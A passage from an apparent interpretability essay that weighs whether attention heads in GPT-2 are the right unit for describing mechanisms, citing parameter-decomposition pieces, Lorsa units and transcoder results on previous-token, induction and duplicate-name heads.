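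Softmax is also a reason to keep the head as a unit, because it normalises attention scores within each head and not across the whole layer. A pair of VPD pieces may raise the previous token's score in all six heads, but the effect on each head's attention weights depends on the other scores in that head. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore had to calculate the interactions head by head and standardise them before comparing heads. Multitoken transcoders depend even more directly on the heads, because they use the heads' attention patterns.

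Some results from the new methods also support existing head labels. He and colleagues found that only about 25% of their Lorsa units were spread across several original heads. In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues used no circuit labels in training but found a piece for duplicate names in L3H0 and one for induction in L5H5, two heads that already had those labels. Both feed into L8H6, which helps steer the model away from the repeated name.

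The best evidence against using the head as the unit is still query piece 316. Removing it reduced attention to recent tokens across several heads, and ablating heads one at a time could not have shown that they share a mechanism. For that behaviour, "previous-token head" refers to the head where the shared mechanism is strongest.

A similar experiment could show whether the word-completing heads in GPT-2's first layer share a mechanism. If VPD found the same query and key pieces in L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7, the three labels would describe one mechanism. If each head had its own pieces, the heads would be separate mechanisms that cover overlapping parts of the vocabulary, and the head would be the right unit for describing them.
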